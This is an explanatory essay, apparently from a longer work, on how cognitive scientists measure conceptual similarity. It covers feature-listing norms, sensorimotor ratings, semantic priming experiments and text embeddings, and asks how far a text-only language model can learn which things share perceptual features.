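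Unlike the cosine, the contrast model allows *a* to be more similar to *b* than *b* is to *a*. Tversky reports that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea, and we say that a portrait resembles a person, not the other way round. The model can produce this asymmetry when α is larger than β, because the distinctive features of the thing we are describing then lower the similarity more than those of the thing we compare it with. Suppose θ and α are 1, β is 0 and every feature counts equally. The banana's similarity to the lemon is then 2, because they share two features and the banana has none that the lemon lacks, while the lemon's similarity to the banana is 1, because the lemon is also sour.

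Tversky also objected to treating similarity as closeness in a space, where two things that are both near a third can't be very far from each other. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because both are in the Caribbean, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were hardly similar. A single score for each pair doesn't show that the first comparison is based on geography and the second on politics.

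These objections apply to the cosine as much as to other symmetrical measures, including the usual comparison of two embeddings. It is less clear how much the symmetry matters in practice, since later experiments found asymmetries in people's ratings only under fairly narrow conditions. The dependence on context seems harder to avoid. In Tversky's account, people draw a short list of relevant features from a much larger store of knowledge each time they compare two things, but feature norms contain one fixed list per concept, which participants produced without any comparison in mind. *Respects for Similarity* quotes the psychologists Murphy and Medin, who concluded that the weight of a feature varies so much with context and task that there is no unique answer to how similar two things are.

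*On the similarity of features* makes a further criticism, that we identify features by judging similarity, so they can't be the independent ingredients from which similarity is made. For example, the yellow of a lemon is not quite the yellow of a canary, so somebody has to decide that they are alike enough to share a column, just as somebody decided that "made of cloth" and "made of fabric" were one feature. The cosine can still be useful, but its value depends on judgments that people made before calculating it.

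### Weighting distinctive and correlated features

One can also weight the features before computing the cosine. A common approach gives more weight to distinctive features, on the assumption that sharing a rare property is stronger evidence of similarity than sharing a common one. Many things are yellow, for example. If we halve the counts for "yellow" in the original table, the similarity of lemon and canary falls from .32 to .11, while that of lemon and banana falls only from .82 to .73. Buchanan and colleagues mention one such weighting scheme, pointwise mutual information, that users could calculate from their data. It scores a feature by how much more often it occurs with a concept than one would expect from how common each is overall. Giving more weight to a feature found in only one concept makes that concept less similar to all the others.

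McRae and his co-authors tried something different in the 1997 study. Their assumption was that people learn which features go together, such as fur and whiskers, and use these patterns when they work out what a word means. They found 1,190 pairs of features that tended to occur in the same concepts, and gave every concept a score on each pair:

- If people listed neither feature for the concept, the score is 0. A carrot gets 0 for "flies" and "has feathers".
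- If people listed both, the score is the sum of the two counts. For an eagle, 13 people wrote that it flies and 16 that it has feathers, so it gets 29.
- If people listed only one, the score is that feature's count with a minus sign. For an ostrich, 22 people mentioned feathers and nobody wrote that it flies, so it gets −22.

They then calculated cosines from these scores. Sofa and couch rose to .96, while pineapple and coconut fell from .42 to .22.

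To compare the two measures, McRae and colleagues used semantic priming, in which people recognize a word faster after a related one. Students saw a word such as "eagle" for a fifth of a second, then a target such as "hawk", and answered a question about the target, such as whether it was animate. They answered in 760 milliseconds on average after a similar word and 807 after a dissimilar one. The researchers then checked which measure predicted the size of this difference for each of 88 pairs.

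For manufactured objects, the ordinary cosine predicted 15% of the variation in response times that remained after allowing for how quickly people responded to each target following an unrelated word. The correlated pairs added almost nothing. For living things, the ordinary cosine was not a reliable predictor, but the correlated pairs accounted for 25% of the remaining variation. McRae and colleagues had expected something like this because features are correlated more often in living things, where about 11% of feature pairs were correlated, compared with 6% for manufactured objects.

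The pattern changed when other students took their time and rated the similarity of the same word pairs from 1 to 7. The ordinary cosine predicted 33% of the variation in ratings for manufactured objects and 12% for living things, and adding the correlated feature pairs did not reliably improve either prediction. The better measure therefore depends on whether the goal is to predict a fast response or a considered judgment.

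The result for living things is also fragile. It comes from 34 pairs, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the negative scores or included features that occurred in only one concept. It supports taking correlated features seriously, but gives little reason to replace the ordinary cosine in general.

Neither measure handles a pair like cow and bull well. The students wrote that a cow is female, docile and produces milk, and that a bull is male, aggressive and has horns. The cosine was .25, which ranked the pair 79th of 88, but it ranked 25th in the ratings, presumably because people know that they are the same kind of animal.

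### Do different sets of norms give the same similarities?

A measure of similarity is of limited use if a new group of participants would produce different scores. Devereux and colleagues checked this for the 415 concepts that their norms share with McRae's. They excluded category labels, used the same cutoff of five people, and calculated the cosine for each of the almost 86,000 pairs of concepts in both datasets. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was .62, where 1 would mean that both ranked all the pairs in the same order.

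This is substantial agreement, but it leaves a lot of room for differences. A language model whose similarities correlate at about .6 with the McRae norms matches them roughly as well as a second group of people did. The remaining disagreement could be noise in the norms, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks something people know.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers process the answers. In all ten of the largest categories, concepts were more similar to one another in the CSLB norms than in McRae's. Devereux and colleagues suggest this is because they made sure every concept had close relatives in the set and because their software caught more synonyms. The synonyms seem the more direct explanation. The cosine for moose and buffalo depends only on what people listed for those two animals, so adding an elk to the dataset can't change it unless it also changes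 how researchers merge phrases that mean the same thing.

Buchanan and colleagues took words that occur in more than one dataset and calculated the cosine between each word's feature lists in different datasets. The average was .67 between their own lists and McRae's, .66 between their own and those of the psychologists Vinson and Vigliocco, and .72 between McRae's and Vinson and Vigliocco's. On average, then, two lists for the same concept were rather less similar than the lists for "sofa" and "couch" in the 1997 data, although the coding also differs. These averages are for features that the researchers had reduced to root words. Without that step, they were only .55, .54 and .45.

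The similarity scores seem more stable than the individual lists. Buchanan and colleagues compared cosines from the original phrases in the McRae and Vinson–Vigliocco norms with cosines from their own root-word coding, and found a correlation of .84. But their pooled dataset includes the answers those phrases came from, so the correlation mainly shows that the scores stay similar when the coding changes. It is weaker evidence that they would stay similar with different participants.

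Collecting feature lists in a different language appears to make little difference, at least for familiar objects. Kivisaari, Hultén and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic feature norms*, collected lists in Finnish and compared them with the CSLB and Vinson–Vigliocco norms, using 98 nouns that occur in all three. The Finnish instructions suggested questions such as what the thing does, where it belongs and what it is for. Unlike McRae's, they did not guide participants through the senses.

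Kivisaari and colleagues trained a regression on 97 of the 98 nouns to convert a noun's row in one dataset into its row in another. They then applied it to the remaining noun and checked which of the 98 real rows was closest to the prediction. For Finnish to CSLB, the closest row belonged to the right noun 11% of the time (chance was 1%) and to a noun in the right category 81% of the time (chance was 9%). The results between the two English datasets were similar, at 8% or 10% for the noun and 85% or 88% for the category, depending on the direction.

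The datasets agree well on what kind of thing a word names, but much less well on the specific thing. Part of the reason must be that 97 examples are very few for learning to convert between lists with over a thousand possible features. Still, most mistakes stayed within the right category, which fits the concern that category membership accounts for much of the agreement.

### Rating words on fixed scales

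Rated norms avoid many of the problems of listing because researchers choose the dimensions in advance. Participants score each word on every dimension instead of having to think of features to write.

The largest set for English is *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019), which covers 39,707 words. People rated how much they experience what a word names on 11 scales, each from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly). Six scales concern perception: touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision and interoception (sensations inside the body). The other five concern action with the hand or arm, foot or leg, mouth or throat, the rest of the head, and the torso. Lynott and colleagues chose dimensions that correspond to separate regions of the brain.

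About 3,500 people rated the words on Mechanical Turk, and each score is based on an average of 18 or 19 ratings. The raters agreed well, with reliability between .85 and .96 across the scales, where 1 is perfect. Of the six perceptual ratings, vision was highest for 74% of words, including "cloud" and "mirror", and smell was highest for fewer than 1%, such as "skunk".

Lynott and colleagues suspect that people need a more detailed idea of a word's meaning to rate each sense separately than to rate only how concrete the word is. Only 46% of the people asked to rate "languidly" on the perceptual scales felt they knew the word, compared with 90% in an earlier study that asked only about concreteness.

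*Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation* (Binder, Conant and colleagues, 2016) describes words by attributes that correspond to sensory, motor, emotional and other processes in the brain. It uses these attributes instead of traditional features because traditional features are themselves complex concepts. The data published on the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Brain-Based Semantic Representations* page contain ratings of 535 words on 65 attributes, along with each word's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. The Binder ratings use about six times as many attributes as the Lancaster norms but cover far fewer words.

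### Sensorimotor distance

Researchers can turn ratings into a similarity score the same way they do with feature counts. In *Sensorimotor distance*, Wingfield and Connell (2022) calculated the cosine between two words' 11 Lancaster ratings and subtracted it from 1, so smaller numbers mean more similar words. Because every word has a rating on every dimension, they could compare over 788 million pairs, while the 4,436 concepts in Buchanan and colleagues' norms allow about 10 million.

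"Alligator" and "monster" are fairly close on this measure because people mostly see both, hear them to some extent and rarely smell them. "Alligator" and "daydream" are far apart. But "hyphen" and "colorfast" are almost identical, with a distance of .002, and the average distance between any two words is only .195. Most words get a fairly high score for vision and low scores for taste and smell, so their profiles are similar even when their meanings have little in common.

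Wingfield and Connell tested the measure on three collections of human similarity judgments. They compared it with feature overlap scores from Buchanan and colleagues' norms, CBOW embeddings trained on text, and distance in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy of categories. For each collection, they looked for the combination of measures that best predicted people's judgments.

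| Human judgments | Word pairs | Measures in the best combination, strongest first | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim | 181 | CBOW, sensorimotor distance | 53% |
| SimLex | 669 | WordNet, sensorimotor distance, feature overlap | 34% |
| MEN | 1,251 | CBOW, sensorimotor distance, feature overlap, WordNet | 65% |

Sensorimotor distance was the second-best predictor in all three collections, ahead of feature overlap. Wingfield and Connell also found that adding it to any one of the other measures improved the predictions. The text embeddings were the strongest predictor in two collections but dropped out as a predictor in the third. The questions people answered may partly explain these results. The MEN participants chose which of two word pairs was more closely related, and words such as bee and honey can be related without being similar.

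Feature overlap was not the best single measure of what people mean by similarity, and in the smallest collection it added nothing to the other measures. The comparison may be a little unfair to feature lists, though, because Buchanan and colleagues split phrases into single words. Norms that keep phrases such as "has four legs" together might have done better.

Wingfield and Connell describe their measure as grounded because its dimensions refer directly to the senses and the body. But the ratings, like feature norms, come from people who read a word and drew on their own experience. Wingfield and Connell accept this, and regard the ratings as a reasonable proxy for recordings of brain activity during real experience, which nobody could collect for 40,000 words.

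### What lists and ratings each leave out

A rating scale collects an answer on every dimension for every word. In the McRae norms, "toy" has no features related to perception or action, although people see and handle toys. A participant asked to rate "toy" for vision and touch has to consider both. Ratings also record degree, so "skunk" can be rated high for smell and "lemon" somewhat lower. They work for abstract words too. In the SimLex data, sensorimotor distance predicted similarity about as well for pairs such as "inexpensive" and "cheap" as for pairs such as "drizzle" and "rain".

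But the Lancaster scales measure how much people experience a thing by sight, not what it looks like. A lemon and a lime could have the same score for vision, although one is yellow and the other green. The scales also can't record that a lemon grows on a tree or that a canary is a bird. A feature list can include all of these facts, and it shows which ones people thought worth mentioning. Finer scales like Binder's capture more of the sensory detail, but only along dimensions the researchers chose beforehand.

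The two kinds of norms therefore test different things in a text-only model. A model that matches the Lancaster ratings may have learned that people taste and smell lemons without having learned that lemons are sour. Agreement with feature norms would be better evidence that it had learned that lemons are sour, unless the agreement comes mostly from knowing that lemons are fruit.

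## Do feature norms reflect sensory experience more directly than text statistics do?

Feature norms can record that lemons are sour, but they don't show whether the participant who wrote "sour" was remembering the taste or just knew that the two words often go together. Feature norms reflect sensory experience more directly than text statistics do only if participants wrote a good part of the lists by recalling tastes and sights.

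Researchers have sometimes built models on the assumption that feature norms reflect sensory experience more directly than text statistics do. Silberer and Lapata (2012), in *Grounded Models of Semantic Representation*, combined text statistics with feature norms and used the norms as a stand-in for what people perceive. This substitution works only if the norms contain information that text doesn't supply.

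### Do people list what they imagine?

McRae's instructions include questions about the five senses, which more or less invite participants to imagine the thing. Barsalou thinks participants would do so even without those questions. As Buchanan and colleagues describe his view, people build a mental model of the concept from experience and use it to list its features.

Besides the similarity between ordinary lists and lists from people told to form an image, there is some evidence that visibility affects which features people list. People mention roots more often for a rolled-up lawn, where the roots are visible, than for a lawn, where they are hidden. Someone reciting stored facts about lawns would have no obvious reason to do this. Follow-up experiments counted against the explanation that the words "rolled-up" direct attention to the underside. In those experiments, the effect also appeared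 with unfamiliar phrases, for which participants had no ready memory to draw on.

Pattullo, Matić Škorić and colleagues (2025), in *Sensorimotor dominance in semantic feature listings*, tested the broader idea that people favour features they can see, hear or touch, whatever the concept. For example, people would list "tail" for "dog", and even for "justice" they would list something tangible, such as "lawyers". The researchers gave every concept and feature in Buchanan and colleagues' norms a published concreteness rating, which measures the extent to which people can perceive what a word names.

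The concreteness of a concept correlated at .83 with the average concreteness of its features. People mostly listed concrete features for concrete concepts and abstract features for abstract ones, such as "freedom" for "liberty". If the bias were strong, the features would have been about equally concrete for every concept. Adding familiarity, word frequency and several other variables explained only about 2% more of the variation.

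Pattullo and colleagues still see a moderate bias, because their regression line has an intercept of 2.78. They read this as the predicted concreteness of the features of a concept whose own concreteness is zero, and conclude that even the most abstract concepts have features more concrete than themselves. But this would probably happen without any bias, because the features of the most abstract concept can only be equally abstract or more concrete.

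The meaning of the intercept is also unclear. According to the note under the results, the researchers centred the predictors on their means, which would make 2.78 the value for a concept of *average* concreteness. A second regression, on nearly the same concepts and with the same note, has an intercept of 6.45. If the predictors were centred in both regressions, both intercepts should be close to the average concreteness of the features, so at least one of the notes must be wrong.

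Two further predictions did somewhat better. People listed more features for concrete concepts (a correlation of .39) and agreed more about which features to list (.29), though concreteness explained only 15% and 8% of the variation. Both results are consistent with people reading features off a mental image, but neither shows that they do. Even a concrete feature may have nothing to do with sensory memory. "Lawyers" is a concrete answer to "justice", for example, but hardly anyone learned that connection from sensory experience of justice.

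### Do people list words that go together?

Alternatively, many features may come to mind because of language. Louwerse and Connell (2011) point out that reading "sour" may also activate "lemon" and "acid" without involving the part of the brain that processes taste. But according to Banks, Wingfield and Connell (2021), current theories hold that concepts depend on both simulated experience and statistical patterns in language. In Barsalou's own later theory, a word first activates other words, and a simulation follows more slowly.

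Santos, Chaigneau, Simmons and Barsalou (2011) applied this theory to feature listing. They proposed that a list comes from two mechanisms, word association and the simulation of a situation, and predicted which types of feature would appear and in what order. If word association is faster, a participant's first few answers should depend most on language.

*What comes to mind first* (2021) tested these predictions on an existing set of Spanish feature lists, and the results only partly matched them. The main discrepancy concerned category labels, such as "fruit" for "lemon". The paper also criticises how Santos and colleagues decided which features count as linguistic. This is difficult to decide because the same answer can come from either language or sensory experience. "Sour" looks like a sensory feature of lemons, but it is also a word one would expect near "lemon" in a recipe.

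Pattullo and colleagues expect the opposite order. They think people start with what they can see in a mental image and, when they run out of visible features, turn to knowledge learned through language, such as that dogs are loyal. They couldn't check this because Buchanan and colleagues' norms don't include the order in which people listed features. Most similarity scores ignore order too. If Santos and colleagues are right, the features at the top of each list are the least sensory, but a cosine based on production frequency doesn't take their position into account.

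*Principled connections guide semantic feature production* proposes, as a third explanation, that the features people recall depend on generalisations about what a normal member of a kind is like or does. For example, people often recall that scissors cut things but tend not to recall that they have handles. Handles would be hard to miss in a mental picture of scissors, so people can't simply be describing everything in the picture. A supporter of simulation could reply that people imagine *using* scissors, with their attention on the paper.

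Category labels and encyclopedic facts, like those in the turtle list, suggest that people describe more than what they have sensed. People also don't need every sense to write a list, since researchers have collected feature norms from people born blind.

Researchers can estimate the role of word association by comparing feature norms with free association norms, in which people give the first word that comes to mind. Buchanan and colleagues found that 37% of the concept–feature pairs in their combined dataset also appear in the association norms. The figure was 52% for adjectives, 36% for nouns and 32% for verbs.

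The overlap also differed between the dataset's source collections, at 52% for the words Buchanan and colleagues normed themselves and 24% for the McRae concepts. They think this is because their own set includes more adjectives and other words that aren't nouns. The gap may also partly reflect differences in how the groups collected features.

Most of the shared pairs were weak associates. On average, 11% of people gave the feature as their first response to the concept, although for some pairs up to 94% did. Features that more people listed also tended to be stronger associates, with a correlation of .39. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that the two tasks produce largely separate information, which seems right. However, the association norms leave out responses that only one person gave, so the real overlap is probably somewhat higher than 37%.

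But overlap with association norms doesn't show that a feature came from language. In one older set of association norms, about 11% of the most common responses were perceptual properties, such as "yellow" for "canary", which people could have given because they pictured the bird. We therefore can't use the 37% to estimate how much of the feature norms is linguistic, or the other 63% to estimate how much is sensory.

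### Low correlations with text and association

Buchanan and colleagues also compared similarity scores for pairs of concepts, such as "lemon" and "banana", rather than for concepts and their features, such as "lemon" and "sour". They used latent semantic analysis (LSA), which compares words by the documents they appear in, along with association strength and a measure of distance in the WordNet dictionary. "Forward" association strength is the share of people who respond to the first word of a pair with the second, and "backward" strength is the reverse. For example, "cheddar" may make people think of cheese far more often than "cheese" makes them think of cheddar.

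| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Feature overlap and LSA | .18 |
| Feature overlap and forward association strength | .06 |
| Feature overlap and backward association strength | .14 |
| Feature overlap and WordNet distance | −.18 |
| LSA and forward association strength | .24 |
| LSA and WordNet distance | −.06 |

(WordNet gives larger numbers to less similar words, so a negative correlation means agreement.)

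The correlation of .18 is real, since it comes from 5,590 pairs, but it is small. If feature norms and LSA measured the same thing equally well, we would expect their scores to agree much more. So the scores seem to contain different information, and feature overlap is clearly not the same thing as association strength.

The difference need not be sensory. LSA and WordNet agree even less with each other than either does with feature overlap, and neither uses ratings or lists based on experience. Measures can disagree because one contains more information about categories, because one is noisier, or because they treat words with several meanings differently. We can't tell from a low correlation which of these is responsible.

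The choice of pairs probably also lowered the correlations. Buchanan and colleagues had feature overlap scores for 208,515 pairs, but association strengths for fewer than 7,000 of them. Association norms contain only pairs that somebody produced, so most completely unrelated pairs, such as chair and whale, would be missing. Both measures would give such pairs a score near zero, so including them would increase the agreement. Using the original phrases from the McRae and Vinson–Vigliocco norms instead of single root words roughly doubled the correlation with WordNet distance, to −.39, but slightly lowered the correlation with LSA, to .14.

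LSA is also from the 1990s, and a later model trained on far more text might recover much more of the overlap. A low correlation with LSA is therefore weak evidence about text in general.

### Does priming depend on association or shared features?

A better test would use an outside standard, such as a measure of how people's own concepts are organised. Psychologists have often used semantic priming for this. The effect is well established, and *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* found it in data from 25,163 people across 19 languages. But researchers dispute why one word speeds up recognition of another.

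In one family of theories, concepts are points in a network, and activity spreads from each concept to others that people have learned to associate with it. In another, a concept is a pattern of features. Only the second family treats feature overlap itself as the reason that reading "dog" makes "cat" easier to recognise. On this account, the features for fur and claws are already active when the reader reaches "cat".

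Related words are usually related in several ways. Dogs and cats share features, but people also mention them together. Association norms don't separate these kinds of relation. In the older set mentioned above, about a quarter of the most common responses were opposites, such as "night" for "day", and 14% were synonyms, such as "scared" for "afraid". The words in both kinds of pair share most of their features.

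Lucas (2000), in *Semantic priming without association*, pooled 26 studies of word pairs meant to be related in meaning but not associated. These pairs still produced priming, with an average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = .26). Associated pairs produced about twice as much (d = .51). Lucas concluded that meaning alone is enough for priming and that association increases it.

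This supports some role for shared meaning, but not necessarily for shared sensory features. Priming was stronger than average for functional relations and weaker for perceptual ones. If sensory similarity were the main cause, things that look alike should prime each other well. The averages also depend on how well the original researchers removed associations, because Lucas included any study in which they had tried to. Some had checked published norms, others had run their own association tests, and a few didn't explain their method.

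A later review of the individual studies reached the more mixed conclusion that automatic priming depends on both association and shared features. The best evidence for association came from pairs linked only through a third word, such as "lion" and "stripes", which are connected through "tiger". Priming between synonyms, opposites and functionally related words supported a role for shared features. But the review found no automatic priming when people read words for members of the same category or for things that only look alike.

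Priming can be automatic, but it can also come from strategies that depend on what participants notice about the experiment. With enough time, they may guess the next word. If related pairs always contain real words, they may also check whether the two words are related before deciding whether the second is real. Participants in McRae's eagle and hawk experiment answered a question about the second word's meaning, which may have encouraged them to use features they would not otherwise have needed.

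Buchanan and colleagues compared feature overlap with the amount of priming for about 2,500 word pairs in the Semantic Priming Project, a large public dataset. The second word of each pair appeared 200 or 1,200 milliseconds after the first, and participants either decided whether it was a real word or read it aloud. Across these conditions, the correlations between feature overlap and priming ranged from −.05 to .10. Correlations with priming were little better for LSA, ranging from −.20 to .13, and those for forward association strength ranged from −.12 to .07.

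This doesn't show that feature overlap has nothing to do with priming, because the same reasoning would also rule out association and text statistics. Every related pair in the project came from association norms, so the pairs were already related in at least one way. Buchanan and colleagues add that many of them had a feature overlap of zero. A measure that hardly varies across the pairs can't predict much, even if it matters in general.

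Petilli and colleagues (2021) compared text statistics with visual similarity at the same two delays. *Study 2.1*, a chapter on semantic priming, reports that language-based priming was the largest, while vision-based priming was weak at 200 milliseconds and absent at 1,200. The small, early visual effect is still evidence that appearance matters, since a slow strategy can't easily explain it. It also fits poorly with the idea that words always come first and simulations later. The question remains open, and Wang, Isel and Heidlmayr (2026) again set out to separate perceptual, associative and conceptual relations in *Aging Effects on Associative and Conceptual Semantic Priming*, this time at 150 and 300 milliseconds.

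### Comparing experience, text and categories

Fernandino and Conant (2023), in *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing*, designed a priming experiment to compare these kinds of information directly. Thirty-one people decided whether strings of letters were English words. The test contained 210 target nouns, 157 concrete and 53 abstract, and 210 invented words.

Every participant came twice, about a week apart, and saw the same targets with different primes (the words shown before them). One prime was closer in meaning to the target than the other. The prime appeared for 150 milliseconds, a row of hash marks covered it for 50, and then the target appeared, which left little time for guessing. For each target, Fernandino and Conant measured priming as the difference in response time between the two sessions, adjusted for the participant's overall speed.

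They chose the primes by averaging a text-based similarity score and a WordNet score, so that the difference between close and distant primes covered a wide range. No prime was a strong associate of its target. If anything, this selection should have favoured the text and WordNet measures, because it guaranteed that the pairs differed on them.

The researchers then checked which measures of similarity could predict which targets would show the most priming:

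- The main experiential model used people's ratings of 48 of Binder's attributes, such as colour, texture, pleasantness and whether something causes other things to happen. A simpler one used nine of the Lancaster scales, leaving out head and torso actions.
- The five text models were LSA, HAL, word2vec, GloVe and fastText. They all learn from which words occur together or in similar contexts.
- The three category models were WordNet and two sets of categories that the researchers made for the experiment.
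- Feature overlap came from the cosines that Buchanan and colleagues had published, but these were available for only 97 of the 210 targets.

All the measures predicted priming when tested alone. The 48-attribute model did best numerically, explaining 27% of the variation between targets after the researchers averaged the participants' responses. But most differences between measures were small, and several came close to the highest score that the noise in the data allowed.

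Fernandino and Conant therefore used partial correlations, which show whether one measure still predicts priming after allowing for another. For three variables, the formula is:

r(AB, allowing for C) = (r(AB) − r(AC) × r(BC)) ÷ √((1 − r(AC)²) × (1 − r(BC)²))

Suppose A is feature overlap, B is priming and C is GloVe. The numerator is the correlation between feature overlap and priming, minus the part we would expect simply because both are correlated with GloVe. The denominator rescales the result to the usual range from −1 to 1.

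The 48-attribute model still predicted priming when the researchers controlled for any one of the text or category models, but none of those models reliably predicted priming when the researchers controlled for the 48 attributes. The 48-attribute model still correlated with priming at .18 after they controlled for the best text model and the best category model together, and at .19 after they controlled for all eight text and category models.

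These correlations are modest, but one would expect them if experience contributes something to word meaning that the other measures lack. Fernandino and Conant cite an earlier brain-imaging study with a similar result. In that study, the 48 attributes explained everything that word2vec and GloVe could explain about the similarity of brain responses to nouns, plus another 17% of the variation that any model could have explained.

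People's ratings may predict people's behaviour better than text statistics do, whatever the ratings are about. To check this, Fernandino and Conant built another model from 12 attributes, such as familiarity, number and complexity, that don't clearly correspond to major brain systems. It predicted priming less well than nearly all the other models and added much less than the nine Lancaster scales did. The comparison isn't perfect, because the 12 attributes include "large", "dark" and "happy", which surely have something to do with experience. But it does show that ratings don't automatically predict behaviour better than text statistics do.

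"Experience" is a broad term here, since the 48 attributes include time, causes, goals and value as well as the senses. The nine Lancaster scales are a stricter test of sensory and bodily experience, and they gave weaker results. They added information when the researchers controlled for all the text models together or all the category models together, but their contribution was only borderline when the researchers controlled for both groups.

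Concreteness is also a possible confound. Differences in concreteness between the two primes correlated with priming at .18, before correction for the number of tests. The 48 attributes contain a lot of information about how concrete a word is, so part of their advantage could come from concreteness in general rather than from the particular colours, sounds or movements people associate with a word.

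### Listed features did worse than ratings

Feature overlap also predicted priming, with a correlation of .46 for the 97 targets. This was not reliably different from the other measures. But after Fernandino and Conant allowed for GloVe, feature overlap no longer made a significant contribution. The same happened with fastText, WordNet and the 48-attribute model. In the other direction, nearly all the other measures still predicted priming after they allowed for feature overlap. (LSA did so in one of the two analyses.)

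This result casts doubt on the idea that feature lists reflect experience more directly than text statistics do. If the lists contained substantial sensory information that text lacks, and this information affected priming, feature overlap should have kept some of its predictive power once GloVe was in the analysis, as the 48 attributes did. So the experiment supports experience as one basis of meaning, but gives a reason to doubt that listed features measure that experience well.

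Several things could explain the difference. The ratings cover every attribute for every word, whereas the lists have gaps. The lists also contain many category facts, or features that go along with categories, which would explain why WordNet could account for their contribution. GloVe may have learned much of the rest from sentences that mention the same properties. People may still have been imagining lemons when they wrote "sour", so their lists could come from experience and yet contain little that a text model couldn't find elsewhere.

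The missing contribution could also be a matter of sample size. Suppose GloVe has a correlation of .50 with priming and .70 with feature overlap. (Both numbers are invented.) Using the real correlation of .46 for feature overlap, the formula gives:

(.46 − .70 × .50) ÷ √((1 − .49) × (1 − .25)) = .18

That is about as much as the 48 attributes added beyond the best text and category models. It would be fairly clear evidence with 210 targets, but with 97 it would be borderline and could easily fail a test that corrects for multiple comparisons. The nonsignificant result therefore doesn't mean that feature overlap contributes nothing, although other measures did contribute beyond feature overlap with the same 97 targets.

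Buchanan and colleagues split phrases into single words, which may have put feature overlap at a further disadvantage. Many of the scores are also zero. When two measures partly reflect the same thing, the less precise one tends to look redundant if both are in the analysis, so a fuller table of features might do better.

Wingfield and Connell found a similar result for considered judgments, where sensorimotor ratings did better than feature overlap. But feature overlap still added something in two of their three collections, so the priming result may not apply when people have time to think about how two things are alike.

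### Would newer language models change the result?

All five text models in the priming experiment were fairly old. They give each word a single embedding, so "bank" has the same one whether the sentence is about rivers or money. Large language models adjust their representation of a word to its context, and have learned from much more text. Perhaps they would account for what the 48 attributes added.

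Fernandino and Conant accept that a different text model might do better, but they reply that the comparison already favoured text in one respect, because engineers had tuned word2vec, GloVe and fastText to predict words well, whereas nobody had tuned the 48 attributes to predict anything. Giving more weight to the attributes that matter most would probably improve the attribute model too. This is a fair reply, but the experiment did not compare a different text model with a weighted attribute model.

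The ability to use context might not help much here, since participants saw single words rather than sentences. Learning from more text could still help, because a model trained on many more descriptions of lemons has had more chances to learn how they taste, what they feel like and what people do with them.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* gives some reason not to assume that a newer model will do better. It examined how well GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, predicts people's brain responses to text. In one dataset, GloVe, together with the position of words and the rate at which they appeared, accounted for over 85% of what GPT-2 XL could explain. In the other two, position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% and nearly 100%. A later model can therefore owe most of its apparent success to things a simpler one also captures. But brain responses to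 passages are quite different from priming between single words, and GPT-2 XL is now far behind current models.

Researchers still use the older embeddings. *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a 2026 study of people with language difficulties after a stroke, names word2vec and GloVe as its examples of text-based models. Fernandino and Conant have published their data and code, so another team could add embeddings from a large language model without repeating the experiment. That model should be trained only on text, so that none of its knowledge comes from pictures.

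If those embeddings accounted for everything that the 48 attributes explain, that would be good evidence that text contains more information about experience than the older models could extract, but it wouldn't show that people get their concepts from text. Fernandino and Conant point out that how people use words depends partly on what the world is like, so text models can learn about experience indirectly. They expect this to work only up to a point, because writers rarely mention what everyone already knows, such as that two solid objects can't be in the same place at once. People who write feature lists leave out the same kind of fact, which may be one reason feature overlap added so little to GloVe.

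## How could a model trained only on text learn which things share features?

Since feature overlap added so little to GloVe, text apparently contains much of what people write in feature lists. A model could learn these features from statements that a thing has a property, from the contexts that two words share, or by inferring a property from a thing's category. These methods work for different features, and one hard case is learning that lemons and canaries are both yellow.

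### Statements, contexts and categories

The simplest way is to learn from text that states each thing's features. One writer might mention that lemons are sour and another that rhubarb is sour. If a model connects "sour" with each word, it has what it needs to learn that lemons and rhubarb share a feature, even if no sentence mentions both. In the same way, "a bowl of yellow lemons" and "a yellow canary" can link lemon to canary, although hardly anyone has a reason to write about the two together.

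Shared contexts can make two words similar even if nobody states what the things have in common. Suppose a small collection of texts never mentions lemons and oranges together. The table gives invented counts of how often each word occurs near four other words.

| Word | peel | squeeze | cage | sing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 30 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Orange | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Canary | 0 | 0 | 30 | 40 |

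The cosine for lemon and orange is .96, and the cosine for lemon and canary is 0. Adding a column for "yellow", with a count of 10 for both lemon and canary, raises their cosine only to .04, because people otherwise write different things about fruit and pet birds. The shared colour gave the pair a cosine of .32 in the invented feature lists, where most participants mentioned it. So the link between lemon and canary is in the text, but it has little effect on a single similarity score.

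The counts also don't show why lemons and oranges are alike, so a model could score them as similar without any information about juice or pips.

*Statistical Analysis of Multisensory and Text-Derived Representations on Concept Learning* shows roughly how well shared contexts reveal shared features. For each concept in the McRae norms, the researchers found the concept that shared the most features with it, then checked how highly two sets of text embeddings ranked that neighbour. Accordion's closest neighbour was saxophone, which ranked fifth in GloVe and fourth in word2vec. Blueberry's was plum, which ranked 12th and 69th. The median rank was 9 in both sets, so the embeddings usually put the right word near the top. But in each of the researchers' five example pairs, both concepts belong to the same broad category, like truck and van, and the result gives little evidence about similarities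 that cross categories.

Inference from category helps most with words that rarely appear in text. A model might come across "dunnock" only once, in a sentence that describes it as a small bird. If the model has learned that birds have wings and feathers, it can assign both to the dunnock, which then overlaps with robins and canaries. This needn't involve an explicit rule. The dunnock's representation might simply end up near those of other birds, so that whatever the model has learned about them carries over. (Experiments on property inheritance, which come later, test whether models do this.)

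A model can't infer a dunnock's colour from the fact that it is a bird, since birds come in many colours. It also can't infer that lemons and canaries share a colour from the fact that one is a fruit and the other a bird. The link between them therefore depends on people writing that each is yellow.

### Why text contains traces of perception

Writers have usually seen, handled or tasted the things they write about. "Squeeze" occurs near "lemon" because lemons are soft and full of juice, and "cage" occurs near "canary" because canaries would otherwise fly away. The psychologist Max Louwerse's symbol interdependency hypothesis holds that language encodes many of the relations people perceive in the world, so a reader can often rely on connections between words and needs to link only some words to experience.

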